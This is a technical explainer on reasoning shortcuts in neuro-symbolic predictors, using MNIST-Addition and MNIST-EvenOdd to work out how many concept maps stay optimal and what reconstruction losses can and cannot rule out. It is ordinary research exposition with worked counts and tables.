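# Reconstruction and contrastive losses against reasoning shortcuts: what they guarantee and where they fail

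## What reasoning shortcuts are and how they are counted

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine-learning model with two parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns an input such as a photograph into a probability distribution over human-readable concepts ("red light", "pedestrian", "the digit 4"). A logical layer then derives the answer, usually called the label, from those concepts using rules that people wrote in advance. The design is attractive for uses like driving or medical diagnosis because engineers can make the output obey the rules and people can inspect the concepts behind a decision. Engineers can also reuse the trained extractor with different rules.

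Inspection and reuse only work if each concept matches the thing it is named after. Developers rarely have labels for the concepts because annotation is expensive, so they train the whole model on final answers and hope that the rules will lead it to learn the intended concepts. Often the rules are also compatible with other concepts, so a model can answer every training example correctly with the wrong ones. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) named this failure a reasoning shortcut in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*.

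The usual example is a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If its extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine using the same extractor in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, which would then drive on even with people in the road.

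Two kinds of training objective might prevent this without concept labels. A reconstruction loss penalises the model when a second network fails to rebuild the input from the predicted concepts. A contrastive loss (InfoNCE is the best known) rewards the model for distinguishing an altered copy of an input from the other inputs in the batch. To judge either loss, it helps to know what a shortcut is and how many a given task has.

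### Two digits and their sum

Most of the theory uses a toy task called MNIST-Addition. Each input x is a pair of images of handwritten digits from MNIST, and the label y is the sum of the two digits. The concept vector c = (c₁, c₂) holds the digits, and the knowledge K is the single rule y = c₁ + c₂. The training data never include labels for the individual digits.

Write β(c) for the label that the rules assign to a concept vector, so that β(4, 5) = 9. DeepProbLog, the neuro-symbolic predictor in which researchers have worked out most of the results, gives a label the probability

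p(y | x) = Σ_c 1[β(c) = y] · p(c | x)

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all hundred pairs of digits and keeps those that add up to y. In this task DeepProbLog also predicts the two digits independently, so p(c | x) is the product p(c₁ | x₁) · p(c₂ | x₂). For images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, the likelihood is therefore a sum of ten products: 0 with 9, 1 with 8, and so on up to 9 with 0. Training adjusts the network so that the average of log p(y | x) over the training set becomes as large as possible.

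That sum does not distinguish (4, 5) from the other nine pairs. An extractor that puts all its probability on (5, 4), or on (0, 9), reaches a likelihood of 1 on this example, just as the correct one does. In their continual-learning paper, Marconato and colleagues proved more generally that the likelihood is at its maximum if and only if, for every training example, the extractor puts all its probability on concept vectors that yield the given label.

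A reasoning shortcut is a concept extractor that attains the best possible label likelihood on the training data with concepts that differ from the true ones. If an extractor has bad concepts and a poor likelihood, it is an ordinary training failure, which longer training or more examples may cure. A shortcut is already at the optimum, so label accuracy does not reveal the problem and further optimisation cannot improve the likelihood.

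Reasoning shortcuts also affect the Semantic Loss, which turns the rules into a penalty on inconsistent predictions, and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. Both can behave differently from DeepProbLog when the extractor spreads its probability over several concept vectors. When it puts all its probability on one vector for each input, the rules yield the same label in all three systems, so they have the same shortcuts of this kind.

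### From extractors to concept maps

A neural network has millions of weights, so counting shortcuts among weight settings would be infeasible. Two assumptions make the problem finite.

The first assumption, A1, is that inputs determine concepts. Each image arises from a true concept vector g and a style s, such as handwriting, through an invertible function x = f(g, s) that is smooth in s. In principle, one can therefore always recover the digits from the image, and no digit is ambiguous between a 4 and a 9. The second assumption, A2, is that concepts determine labels, so the rules give exactly one label β(g) for every g. Addition satisfies A2, but driving rules that permit two different actions in the same scene violate it.

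If an extractor predicts one concept vector with certainty for each image, and handwriting doesn't affect the prediction, then a function α, the concept map, describes it completely. This function sends each true concept vector to the predicted one. If α(4, 5) = (5, 4), the extractor predicts a 5 followed by a 4 for every picture of a 4 followed by a 5. The correct extractor has α(g) = g for every concept vector g. In the counting paper, Marconato and colleagues show that under A1 these extractors and maps correspond one to one, so counting the maps also counts the extractors.

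Their counting theorem then gives a simple test. Call the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training data the support. Under A1 and A2, a concept map α is optimal if and only if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.

Because the concepts determine the label, the highest achievable log-likelihood is 0, which means probability 1 on the correct label for every input. An extractor that puts all its probability on α(g) gives the correct label probability 1 if that label follows from α(g) under the rules, and probability 0 otherwise. A single 0 makes the log-likelihood minus infinity, so each of these extractors has a log-likelihood of either 0 or minus infinity.

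The number of optimal maps is the number of α's that pass the test. The identity always passes but is not a shortcut, so the formula in the survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it.

A real extractor may spread probability over several concept vectors, or treat one person's 4s differently from another's. Averaging its output over handwriting then gives a mixture of deterministic maps. For DeepProbLog under A1 and A2, every optimal extractor corresponds to a mixture of optimal deterministic maps, so a task with no shortcut among the deterministic maps has no shortcut at all. The survey extends this result to other predictors, provided that splitting probability between concept vectors with different labels always lowers the model's confidence in its top label.

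Any two optimal maps can in theory be mixed in infinitely many optimal ways, but a network that predicts each concept independently can't express all of these mixtures. Suppose the label is 1 whenever two bits differ. Putting half the probability on (0, 1) and half on (1, 0) predicts this label perfectly. Predicting each bit as an independent fair coin flip also puts a quarter of the probability on (0, 0) and a quarter on (1, 1), which halves the likelihood. Without A2, the only optima may be mixtures of maps that are not optimal on their own.

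### How large the count gets

Suppose the network is flexible enough to implement any map, and every possible concept vector occurs in training. The count then has a closed form. Sort the concept vectors by label and write C_y for the set of those that yield y. An optimal map must send each member of C_y to some member of C_y, since anything else would change the label. It may choose freely among them, and it may choose separately for each one. That gives |C_y| options for each of |C_y| vectors, or |C_y|^|C_y| ways to treat the whole set. Choices for different labels don't interact, so the number of optimal maps is

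Π_y |C_y|^|C_y|.

A label with a single concept vector contributes a factor of 1 and does no harm. A label with ten contributes ten billion.

| Task | Concept vectors per label | Optimal maps, including the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 2 and 2 | 2² · 2² = 16 |
| Parity of three bits | 4 and 4 | 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 |
| Sum of two digits | from 1 up to 10 and back to 1 | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ |
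| Go or stop in BDD-OIA | 1, 7 and 280 | 7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰, about 10⁶⁹¹ |

BDD-OIA is a collection of real dashcam frames with 21 yes-or-no concepts per scene. The last row covers only the rules for moving forward and stopping. All four rows assume complete data, so more examples of the same kind would not change any of the counts.

The closed form doesn't hold when the data are incomplete or the network can't express every map, so the solutions have to be enumerated. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat each training label as a constraint on α and prove that counting the shortcuts that satisfy these constraints is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in #P, a standard class of counting problems. Even deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, as hard as deciding whether a logical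 formula has no solution. For practical use, the survey cites countrss, a program that writes the conditions on α as a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions with an approximate solver. It handles only networks that process each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

### Collapse and relabelling

The counts lump together two quite different errors. Takemura and colleagues use a task small enough to show both. There are only four digits, 0 to 3, and the training data hold two kinds of pair: a 0 with a 3, and a 1 with a 2. Both have the sum 3. If the extractor processes each image by itself with the same network, α acts on single digits, and the data require

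α(0) + α(3) = 3 and α(1) + α(2) = 3.

One can choose α(0) freely from four values, which fixes α(3), and likewise α(1), which fixes α(2). So 16 maps are optimal.

One of them leaves 0 and 3 alone but sends 1 to 0 and 2 to 3. Both sums are still correct, but the extractor no longer distinguishes 0 from 1, or 2 from 3. This is called collapse, where two different true concepts, or concept vectors, receive the same prediction. Another optimal map leaves 0 and 3 alone and swaps 1 and 2. Each digit still gets a distinct prediction, but the predictions for 1 and 2 are wrong. This is a relabelling shortcut, and the map is injective, meaning that it never sends two different things to the same value.

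Of the 15 shortcuts in this task, 8 involve collapse and 7 are pure relabellings. An injective solution can send 0 to any of the four digits. α(1) must then differ from both α(0) and α(3), which leaves two choices, so there are eight injective solutions. One of these is the true map, and the other seven are the relabellings.

The proportions vary a good deal from task to task. In MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two fix α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1. The other two allow α(2) to be 2, 3 or 4. Setting α(2) = 3 maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and setting α(2) = 4 maps both 1 and 3 to 1. Both shortcuts therefore collapse two digits into one, and the only injective solution is the correct one, with α(2) = 2.

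A relabelling shortcut can involve more than two concepts. Takemura and colleagues also describe a task with three concepts, 0, 1 and 2, whose rules make 1 the successor of 0, 2 the successor of 1, and 0 the successor of 2. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but rotating all three doesn't, so the two possible rotations remain as shortcuts. Checking a rule set for pairs of interchangeable concepts can therefore find some shortcuts, but it can't certify that the task has none.

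The difference between collapse and relabelling matters for the reconstruction and contrastive losses because only collapse destroys information. If images of 0 and 1 are mapped to the same concept, no model that receives only the concepts can tell the images apart. Relabelling changes the names of the concepts but keeps them distinct. A loss that only measures whether distinctions are preserved can therefore detect collapse, but it has no obvious way to detect relabelling.

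### The running example: MNIST-EvenOdd

Full MNIST-Addition is too easy when the network processes each image separately. Such a network is called a factorised extractor (this design is also called architectural disentanglement), and it usually applies the same weights to every image. The map α then acts on single digits. The training pair (c, c) requires α(c) + α(c) = 2c, so α(c) = c for every digit, and only one of the 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ optimal maps remains.

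MNIST-EvenOdd removes that comfort by thinning out the data. Only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits occur in training. Eight contain only even digits and eight only odd ones. The even half comes from the continual-learning paper of Marconato and colleagues; the counting paper added the odd half. Since the order of two images doesn't affect their sum, each half comes down to four equations:

- Even digits: α(0) + α(6) = 6, α(2) + α(8) = 10, α(4) + α(6) = 10, α(4) + α(8) = 12.
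- Odd digits: α(1) + α(5) = 6, α(3) + α(7) = 10, α(1) + α(9) = 10, α(3) + α(9) = 12.

Each half has five unknowns and four equations, so one unknown is free. For the even digits, let t = α(6). The first equation gives α(0) = 6 − t and the third gives α(4) = 10 − t. The fourth then gives α(8) = t + 2, and the second gives α(2) = 8 − t. Every value must be a digit from 0 to 9. Since 6 − t can't be negative, t is at most 6, and since 10 − t can't exceed 9, t is at least 1. The other expressions stay in range for all six values of t.

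The odd equations have the same form. With s = α(1), they give α(5) = 6 − s, α(9) = 10 − s, α(3) = s + 2 and α(7) = 8 − s, and s also runs from 1 to 6, so one table covers both even and odd digits. The first name in each column heading is for even digits, whose values are in the row for t, and the second is for odd digits, whose values are in the row for s.

| t or s | α(0) or α(5) | α(2) or α(7) | α(4) or α(9) | α(6) or α(1) | α(8) or α(3) |
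|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

No training pair mixes even and odd digits, so any t can go with any s, which gives 6 · 6 = 36 optimal maps. The true map has t = 6 and s = 1, and the other 35 are shortcuts.

They include both kinds of error. With t = 3, the extractor labels both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5. With t = 1 and s = 6, it labels every even digit as an odd one and every odd digit as an even one, swapping 0 with 5 and 1 with 6, for example. The ten digits still get distinct labels and every training sum is correct, even though every digit is mislabeled.

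The appendix of the counting paper gives 7 solutions per half and 49 in total, but the correct figures are 6 and 36. Marconato and colleagues start from ten candidate values for α(8) and rule out 0, 1 and 3. But α(8) = 3 is valid, as the first row of the table shows, and two of the values they keep are not: α(8) = 2 would require α(4) = 10, and α(8) = 9 would require α(0) = −1. The error doesn't affect the theorem or the paper's point that shortcuts remain even when the extractor is factorised.

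### Four causes

The counting theorem also shows where shortcuts come from. Marconato and colleagues identify four factors in it: the rules, the coverage of the data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor. Changing any of them can change the number of optimal maps, and the effects are easy to work out on MNIST-EvenOdd.

The rules determine how many concept vectors share a label. The survey by Marconato and colleagues compares two rules for a pair of yes-or-no concepts. Under y = 2c₁ + c₂, each of the four combinations has its own label, so no shortcut is possible. Under "y is true if c₁ or c₂ is true", three combinations share one label and become interchangeable. If each training pair in MNIST-EvenOdd also had the product of its digits as a second label, all 35 shortcuts would disappear. The pair (0, 6) would require t(6 − t) = 0, which leaves only t = 6, and the pair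 (1, 9) would require s(10 − s) = 9, which leaves only s = 1. This approach needs a second set of labels, and many real tasks have no such convenient second label.

The number of conditions α must meet depends on data coverage. Here, one more kind of training pair would leave only one solution. If the training data also included images of a 0 and a 1 with the label 1, α would have to satisfy (6 − t) + s = 1, or s = t − 5. Within the allowed ranges, only t = 6 and s = 1 fit. But some tasks, such as the parity of two bits, have shortcuts even when all possible combinations occur in training.

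The architecture determines which maps the network can implement. If the extractor for MNIST-EvenOdd processed both images together and could learn any map on pairs, it could send each training pair to any pair of digits with the same sum. There are seven such pairs for the sum 6, nine for 10 and seven for 12. Over the 16 training pairs, that gives (7 · 9 · 9 · 7)⁴, or roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁴, optimal maps on the training data, compared with 36 for the factorised extractor. Factorising the network doesn't always remove every shortcut, though. With shared weights, it does so for the parity of three bits, but for two bits the map that flips both of them remains.

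The remaining factor is the objective, which determines which maps are optimal. So far it has been the label likelihood alone. Concept labels change the objective, and in MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for just the digits 4 and 9 would fix t and s, at least in principle. Reconstruction and contrastive losses also change the objective, but without concept labels. They keep the rules, the data and the maps available to the extractor the same, and add a second term to the training loss in the hope that fewer of the 36 maps will minimise both terms.

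## What perfect reconstruction rules out

Suppose the training data for an addition task contain only a 0 followed by a 1, with the label 1, and a 0 followed by a 2, with the label 2. An extractor that maps every 0 to 1, every 1 to 0 and every 2 to 1 gets both sums right. In the counting paper, Marconato and colleagues use this shortcut to motivate a reconstruction loss. The shortcut collapses 0 and 2 into one concept, so a second network reconstructing single images from that concept would sometimes draw a 2 in place of a 0. Penalising such errors should push the extractor away from the shortcut. However, the theorem they then prove covers a slightly different case and does not rule out this shortcut.

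### The architecture and the loss

The design follows the autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an input and a decoder rebuilds it. Here the concept extractor is part of the encoder. Besides the concepts c, the encoder outputs a style code z, a set of extra latent variables for features such as handwriting that don't affect the label. It predicts the two separately, so p(c, z | x) = p(c | x) · p(z | x). The decoder takes c and z and returns a probability distribution over images, p(x | c, z). The reconstruction loss for an input x is

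R(x) = −E[log p(x | c, z)]

where the expectation runs over the concepts and style codes that the encoder may output for x. The loss is low if the decoder gives the original image a high probability for all the likely values of c and z.

The decoder needs the style code z because a concept vector such as (4, 5) contains nothing about slant or stroke width. Without z, it would have to produce thousands of different images from the same input, and the loss would stay high even for the correct concepts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) avoid this issue in a short workshop paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, by leaving handwriting out of the model. Each concept vector then has exactly one image, so the decoder needs only c, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

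With a style code, a new problem appears. If z contained the digits as well as the handwriting, the decoder could rebuild every image from z alone, and a low loss would be no evidence of good concepts. The counting paper therefore adds a third assumption, A3, that the encoder and the decoder keep content and style apart. For the encoder, this means that the predicted concepts depend only on the true concepts and the style code depends only on the true style:

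p(c, z | g, s) = p(c | g) · p(z | s).

For the decoder, it means that the digits in a rebuilt image depend only on c, and the handwriting depends only on z:

p(g, s | c, z) = p(g | c) · p(s | z).

A1 and A2 describe the data and the rules, but A3 describes the trained networks, and the loss does not enforce it.

Training adds R to the label loss with a positive weight. The correct extractor, paired with a suitable decoder, minimises both terms, so any other model that minimises the sum must also minimise each term, whatever the weight. A concept map α is therefore optimal for the combined loss if it satisfies the earlier condition, β(α(g)) = β(g) on the support, and the condition R imposes. Proposition 6 of the counting paper gives this second condition.

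### Why two concept vectors can't share a prediction

The proof starts by rewriting the average loss. Under A1, every image is x = f(g, s) for exactly one concept vector and one style, so averaging over images is the same as averaging over g and s. Rebuilding the image is then the same as recovering both g and s. (For continuous images, this change of variables also adds a term that depends only on f and the data, which training can't affect.)

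A3 then splits the decoder's probability into a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

E[R] = −E[log p(g | c)] − E[log p(s | z)].

The first term measures how well the decoder recovers the true concepts from the predicted ones. The second does the same for style.

Marconato and colleagues then drop the style term, treating the content term as a lower bound on the whole loss. This bound can fail because handwriting is continuous, so p(s | z) is a density, which can exceed 1 and make the style term negative. The conclusion still holds, because under A3 the style term doesn't depend on the concept map α, so the best maps are the ones that minimise the content term.

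True concepts are discrete, so p(g | c) is an ordinary probability and can't exceed 1. The content term is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if p(g | c) = 1 for every g in the support and every c that the extractor can output for that g.

Now suppose two different true vectors g′ and g″ both lead to the same prediction c. A content term of zero would require p(g′ | c) = 1 and also p(g″ | c) = 1. The probabilities of all the candidates for a given c add up to 1, so both can't hold, and the loss stays above its minimum. If no two vectors in the support share a prediction, on the other hand, a decoder can simply invert α and bring the content term to zero. A deterministic extractor therefore minimises the reconstruction loss if and only if

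α(g′) ≠ α(g″) for any two different g′ and g″ in the support.

In other words, α must be injective on the support. The proof uses neither the labels nor the rules, so it doesn't need A2.

We can also calculate how much a collapse adds to the loss. When several true vectors lead to the same c, the best decoder gives each one a probability equal to its share of the images with that prediction. The content term then equals the conditional entropy of g given c, which is the uncertainty about g that remains once c is known. If two equally common vectors share a prediction, this is log 2, or about 0.69, for each image involved. If one of them accounts for only 1% of those images, the average drops to about 0.06. Both cases are equally suboptimal under the theorem, but separating the two vectors reduces the training loss far less in the second.

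### Extractors that output probabilities

Proposition 6 counts deterministic maps, but most of the proof also applies to an extractor that spreads its probability over several concept vectors. For such an extractor, the content term is zero only if no concept vector c has positive probability under two different true vectors.

If every concept vector occurs in training, perfect reconstruction forces the extractor to be deterministic. There are exactly as many possible predictions as true vectors, so each true vector gets exactly one prediction.

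Mixtures of optimal maps also minimize the label loss. In two-bit parity, one such mixture puts half the probability on the correct bits and half on the bits with both values flipped. The prediction (0, 0) then comes from (0, 0) half the time and from (1, 1) the other half, so no decoder can recover the original. Perfect reconstruction rules out every such mixture and leaves a finite list of maps.

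With incomplete data, some concept vectors never occur as the ground truth in training, and an extractor could spread its probability over these without hurting reconstruction. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the sums already prevent this for a factorised extractor, which predicts each digit independently. If it gave two different digits a positive probability for the same image of a 0, at least one of them would combine with a possible prediction for the neighbouring 6 to give a sum other than 6. The 36 deterministic maps are therefore the only optimal solutions for this extractor.

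### How many maps remain

Combining injectivity with the label condition gives a new count. Suppose again that the network can implement any map and that every concept vector occurs in training. As before, an optimal map sends each member of C_y, the set of concept vectors with label y, to some member of C_y, but now no two of them may go to the same place. In the workshop paper, Marconato and colleagues count these maps like draws without replacement. The first member of C_y has |C_y| options, the second has one fewer, and the last has only one. That gives |C_y|! (factorial) ways to treat the set, and the number of optimal maps is

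Π_y |C_y|!

Their worked example is the parity of three bits. Each of the two labels has four concept vectors, so 4! · 4! = 576 of the 65,536 optimal maps remain. One is the true map, and the other 575 are shortcuts.

The same formula applies to the other tasks with complete data:

| Task | Optimal maps, labels only | Optimal maps with perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 16 | 2! · 2! = 4 |
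| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 4! · 4! = 576 |
| Sum of two digits | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Go or stop in BDD-OIA | about 10⁶⁹¹ | 7! · 280!, about 10⁵⁶⁹ |

For a label with n concept vectors, perfect reconstruction leaves a fraction n!/nⁿ of the maps. This is 50% for n = 2, 9% for n = 4 and about 10⁻¹²⁰ for n = 280. Reconstruction therefore removes nearly all the optimal maps in the larger tasks, but the number left is still enormous because there were so many to begin with.

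The product in the formula equals 1 only if every label has a single concept vector, and in that case the labels alone already identify the concepts. So with complete data and an unrestricted extractor, adding reconstruction never removes all the shortcuts from a task that has them. It can do that only together with something else that narrows the choice of maps, such as a factorised extractor.

Marconato and colleagues also ran the parity task as a small experiment. They trained one network to map the three true bits directly to predicted bits and another to recover the true bits from the predictions, so difficulty recognizing images or handwriting couldn't affect the result. The model learned a shortcut with the label loss alone, and when the reconstruction term was added it learned a different shortcut that gave the right labels and let the second network recover the input. The paper shows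 one learned solution for each objective rather than success rates over many runs, so it illustrates the count but doesn't show how often training reaches the true map.

When only n_y of the vectors in C_y occur in training, the factor for that label is the product of the first n_y terms of |C_y| · (|C_y| − 1) · …. In MNIST-EvenOdd, four training pairs have the sum 6, eight have the sum 10 and four have the sum 12. Seven, nine and seven pairs of digits, respectively, have these sums. With reconstruction, an extractor that processes both images together therefore has 840 · 362,880 · 840, or about 2.6 × 10¹¹, optimal maps on the training data, compared with 2.5 × 10¹⁴ without it. The factorised extractor has only 36 before reconstruction is added, so the loss has a much better chance of ruling out the unintended ones.

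### MNIST-EvenOdd with a joint decoder

The answer depends on the order of the images as well as their sums. The 16 training pairs reduce to eight equations, so each equation must occur in both orders. For example, the data contain both a 0 followed by a 6 and a 6 followed by a 0.

Proposition 6 concerns whole concept vectors, which corresponds to a joint decoder that receives both predicted digits together and rebuilds both images. A map allows perfect reconstruction if it sends the 16 training pairs to 16 different predicted pairs. Since all 36 maps get the sums right, two training pairs can share a prediction only if they have the same sum. Among pairs with the same sum, the first predicted digit determines the second, so only the first predicted digits need to be compared.

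The training pairs that sum to 10 determine almost everything. For the even pairs (2, 8), (8, 2), (4, 6) and (6, 4), the first predicted digits are 8 − t, t + 2, 10 − t and t, respectively. The odd pairs (7, 3), (3, 7), (9, 1) and (1, 9) give the same expressions with s in place of t.

| t or s | First predicted digits for the four pairs with sum 10 | Any repeats? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 3, 9, 1 | no |
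| 2 | 6, 4, 8, 2 | no |
| 3 | 5, 5, 7, 3 | yes |
| 4 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | yes |
| 5 | 3, 7, 5, 5 | yes |
| 6 | 2, 8, 4, 6 | no |

A repeat within a row means that two training pairs share a prediction, so t and s can each only be 1, 2 or 6. An even pair and an odd pair can't share a prediction either. The rows for 2 and 6 contain the same four digits, and the row for 1 contains four others, so one of t and s must be 1 and the other must be 2 or 6. None of these four combinations produces a clash among the pairs with sums 6 and 12.

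| (t, s) | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 become | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 become | Digits that collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | none (the true map) |
| (1, 6) | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 | none |
| (2, 1) | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 and 8 |
| (1, 2) | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 | 3 and 5 |

So a joint decoder removes 32 of the 36 maps. For example, the removed map with t = 3 and s = 1 predicts (3, 3) both for a 0 followed by a 6 and for a 6 followed by a 0, and (3, 7) both for a 6 followed by a 4 and for a 3 followed by a 7. In total, 8 of the 16 training pairs share a prediction with one other pair. If all the pairs are equally common, the content term can't fall below half of log 2, or about 0.35.

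The last two rows of the table are more surprising, since a reconstruction loss is supposed to prevent collapse. With (2, 1), the extractor labels both 0 and 8 as 4, yet a decoder can still rebuild every training image perfectly. It can tell the two apart by the other digit in the image, because a pair containing a 0 never gets the same concept vector as a pair containing an 8. A 0 only occurs next to a 6, which this extractor labels as 2. An 8 only occurs next to a 2 or a 4, which it labels as 6 and 8 respectively. So when the decoder receives a 4 with a 2, the 4 must stand for a 0, and when it receives a 4 with a 6 or an 8, the 4 must stand for an 8.

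The shortcut from the start of this section survives in the same way. It turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 2) into (1, 1). These vectors differ, so a joint decoder can rebuild both inputs even though the extractor maps both 0 and 2 to 1. (If the data also contained (2, 0), it too would become (1, 1), and the reconstruction loss would rule out the shortcut.) In their survey, Marconato and colleagues write that a predictor with a low reconstruction loss can't map different MNIST digits to the same concept. This claim is stronger than Proposition 6 supports, and it is false with a joint decoder.

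More generally, a joint decoder can only help with training vectors that share a label, because the label loss already separates the others. In MNIST-Half, every training label comes from one pair of digits, and the shortcut that maps both 1 and 3 to 1 still allows perfect reconstruction with a joint decoder, whichever order the images come in.

### Decoding one digit at a time

Making the decoder as local as the extractor fixes this. A per-digit decoder reconstructs each image from only that image's concept and style code, so it can't use the neighbouring digit as a clue. The proof of Proposition 6 then applies with a single image as the input and a single digit as the concept vector, so α must be injective on individual digits.

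All ten digits occur in the MNIST-EvenOdd training data, so each needs a different prediction. The five even digits become 6 − t, 8 − t, 10 − t, t and t + 2. These values include repeats when t is 2, 3, 4 or 5 (for t = 2, the first and last are both 4), so t must be 1 or 6. The same is true of s. If t and s were equal, the even and odd digits would receive the same five predictions, so one must be 1 and the other 6.

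The per-digit decoder eliminates all 34 maps that collapse digits, including the two that a joint decoder accepts. This leaves two maps, the true one and one with t = 1 and s = 6 that exchanges every even digit with an odd one. In MNIST-Half, the per-digit decoder leaves only the true map, because both shortcuts there collapse digits.

The design works only when the input splits into separate objects, each with its own concepts. For such inputs, the choice of decoder changes what the loss guarantees, even though the formula for R looks the same in both cases.

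### Why the names stay open

The exchange that survives adds 5 to every digit from 0 to 4 and subtracts 5 from every digit from 5 to 9. Each training pair in MNIST-EvenOdd happens to contain one digit from each group, so the two errors cancel and the sum is right. When both digits come from the same group, the errors add up to 10 in size. For a 0 and a 1, the model predicts 5 + 6 = 11 instead of 1. Of the 84 ordered pairs that don't occur in training, it gets 34 right and 50 wrong.

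For any extractor and decoder, if we apply a one-to-one renaming to the extractor's concept vectors and undo it before the decoder processes them, the rebuilt images and the loss stay the same. If the networks are flexible enough to apply and undo the renaming, the best achievable reconstruction loss is therefore identical for α and every renamed version of it. A better decoder, more data or a heavier weight on R doesn't change this. Only the rules, together with the training labels, can distinguish one set of names from another.

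Takemura and colleagues study this question for one-to-one maps, which are the maps that remain with a per-digit decoder. A search for interchangeable pairs would miss the shortcut here, as in their example with three rotating concepts, because the shortcut differs from the truth by five swaps at once and no single swap is valid. Their greedy algorithm adds constraints until only the intended map is left, which takes at most one round per alternative map. There is one alternative here, so one round is enough, and the added constraint can be any training sum of two digits that are both below 5 or both above 4.

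Another way to deal with wrong names is to accept them during training and correct them later by comparing the predictions with a few labelled examples. How well this works depends on the kind of shortcut. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn the rules as well as the concepts, so the learned concepts have no names at first. It requires each predicted concept to match a single true concept, but allows the concepts to be reordered and their values to be renamed in an invertible way. In the survey, Marconato and colleagues explain that matching concepts to labels afterwards only works under this condition. The full exchange in MNIST-EvenOdd meets the condition, and a table with ten entries would undo the exchange. The map that labels both 0 and 8 as 4 doesn't meet it, because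 no renaming can separate the two digits again.

Injectivity on concept vectors doesn't guarantee this condition either, even with complete data. In three-bit parity, consider the map that exchanges (0, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 1) and leaves the other six vectors unchanged. It is injective and preserves every label. But its second predicted bit equals the true second bit when the first bit is 1 and the opposite of the true third bit when the first bit is 0, so it doesn't correspond to any one true bit. Of the 576 maps that reconstruction doesn't rule out, only 24 just reorder the bits and flip an even number of them. In the other 552, at least one predicted bit mixes several true ones, and correcting the predictions takes a table of whole concept vectors, which doubles in size with each additional bit.

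## Where reconstruction fails in practice

The proof that perfect reconstruction prevents collapse assumes that the predicted concepts carry only content and the style code z carries only style (assumption A3). It also applies only at the exact minimum of the loss. A trained network can violate A3 by encoding style in the concepts or content in z, and it rarely reaches the exact minimum.

### Content in the style code

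In MNIST-EvenOdd, the shortcut with t = 3 and s = 1 gives (0, 6) and (6, 0) the same prediction. The encoder computes z from the same image as the concepts, so z can store the order of the digits as well as the handwriting. The decoder can then rebuild every image, so the reconstruction loss does not rule out the shortcut.

Very little content has to leak into z for this to happen. With this shortcut, z needs one extra bit, and only for the half of the training pairs that share a prediction. Even if the extractor gave all ten digits the same label, distinguishing them would take only about 3.3 bits per digit. If z has enough capacity to encode slant and stroke width, it can probably encode those bits too.

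Researchers know this leak well from image editing, where users combine the content of one picture with the style of another. *Towards Controllable and Photorealistic Region-wise Image Manipulation* (2021) reports that when the model separates the two codes poorly, the combined picture drifts towards the structure of the image that should supply only the style. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021), a survey of medical and other imaging, calls the separation far from trivial and lists the architectures and losses people use to achieve it. These models show that reconstruction alone doesn't keep the codes apart, but they don't show how often a neuro-symbolic predictor would leak, because they have no logical rules and their content codes are usually continuous.

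Swapping codes also tests for leakage, and *Open-Ended Content-Style Recombination Via Leakage Filtering* (2018) uses it to test in both directions. If the decoder draws a 6 when given the content code of a 0 and the style code of a 6, content has leaked into the style code. If both images show a 0, the decoder should reproduce the image that supplied the style code, and any difference suggests that the content code contains style.

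*Towards Controllable and Photorealistic Region-wise Image Manipulation* turns this test into a training loss by encoding the combined picture again and penalising any change in its content code. This only works if the content encoder can already tell the contents apart. Suppose a neuro-symbolic extractor labels both 0 and 6 as 3, and the decoder draws a 6 where it should have drawn a 0. The extractor labels the new picture as 3, the same label it gives a 0, so the penalty is zero. A separate digit classifier would detect the error, but training one requires concept labels.

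Another remedy is to make z too small to hold the content, or to penalise the information it holds. The variational autoencoder is a standard way to do the latter. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and training penalises the distance between this distribution and a fixed one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On average, this penalty is at least as large as the amount of information that z carries about the image. If only z is penalised, information stored in the concepts adds nothing to the penalty, so a collapsed map that needs extra bits in z is penalised more than an injective one.

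*Disentangling Content and Style via Unsupervised Geometry Distillation* (2019) uses a variant that compares z with a style code predicted from the content alone. The model is then penalized only for information in z that the content code lacks. This information includes handwriting, but also any distinction between digits that the content code has lost through collapse.

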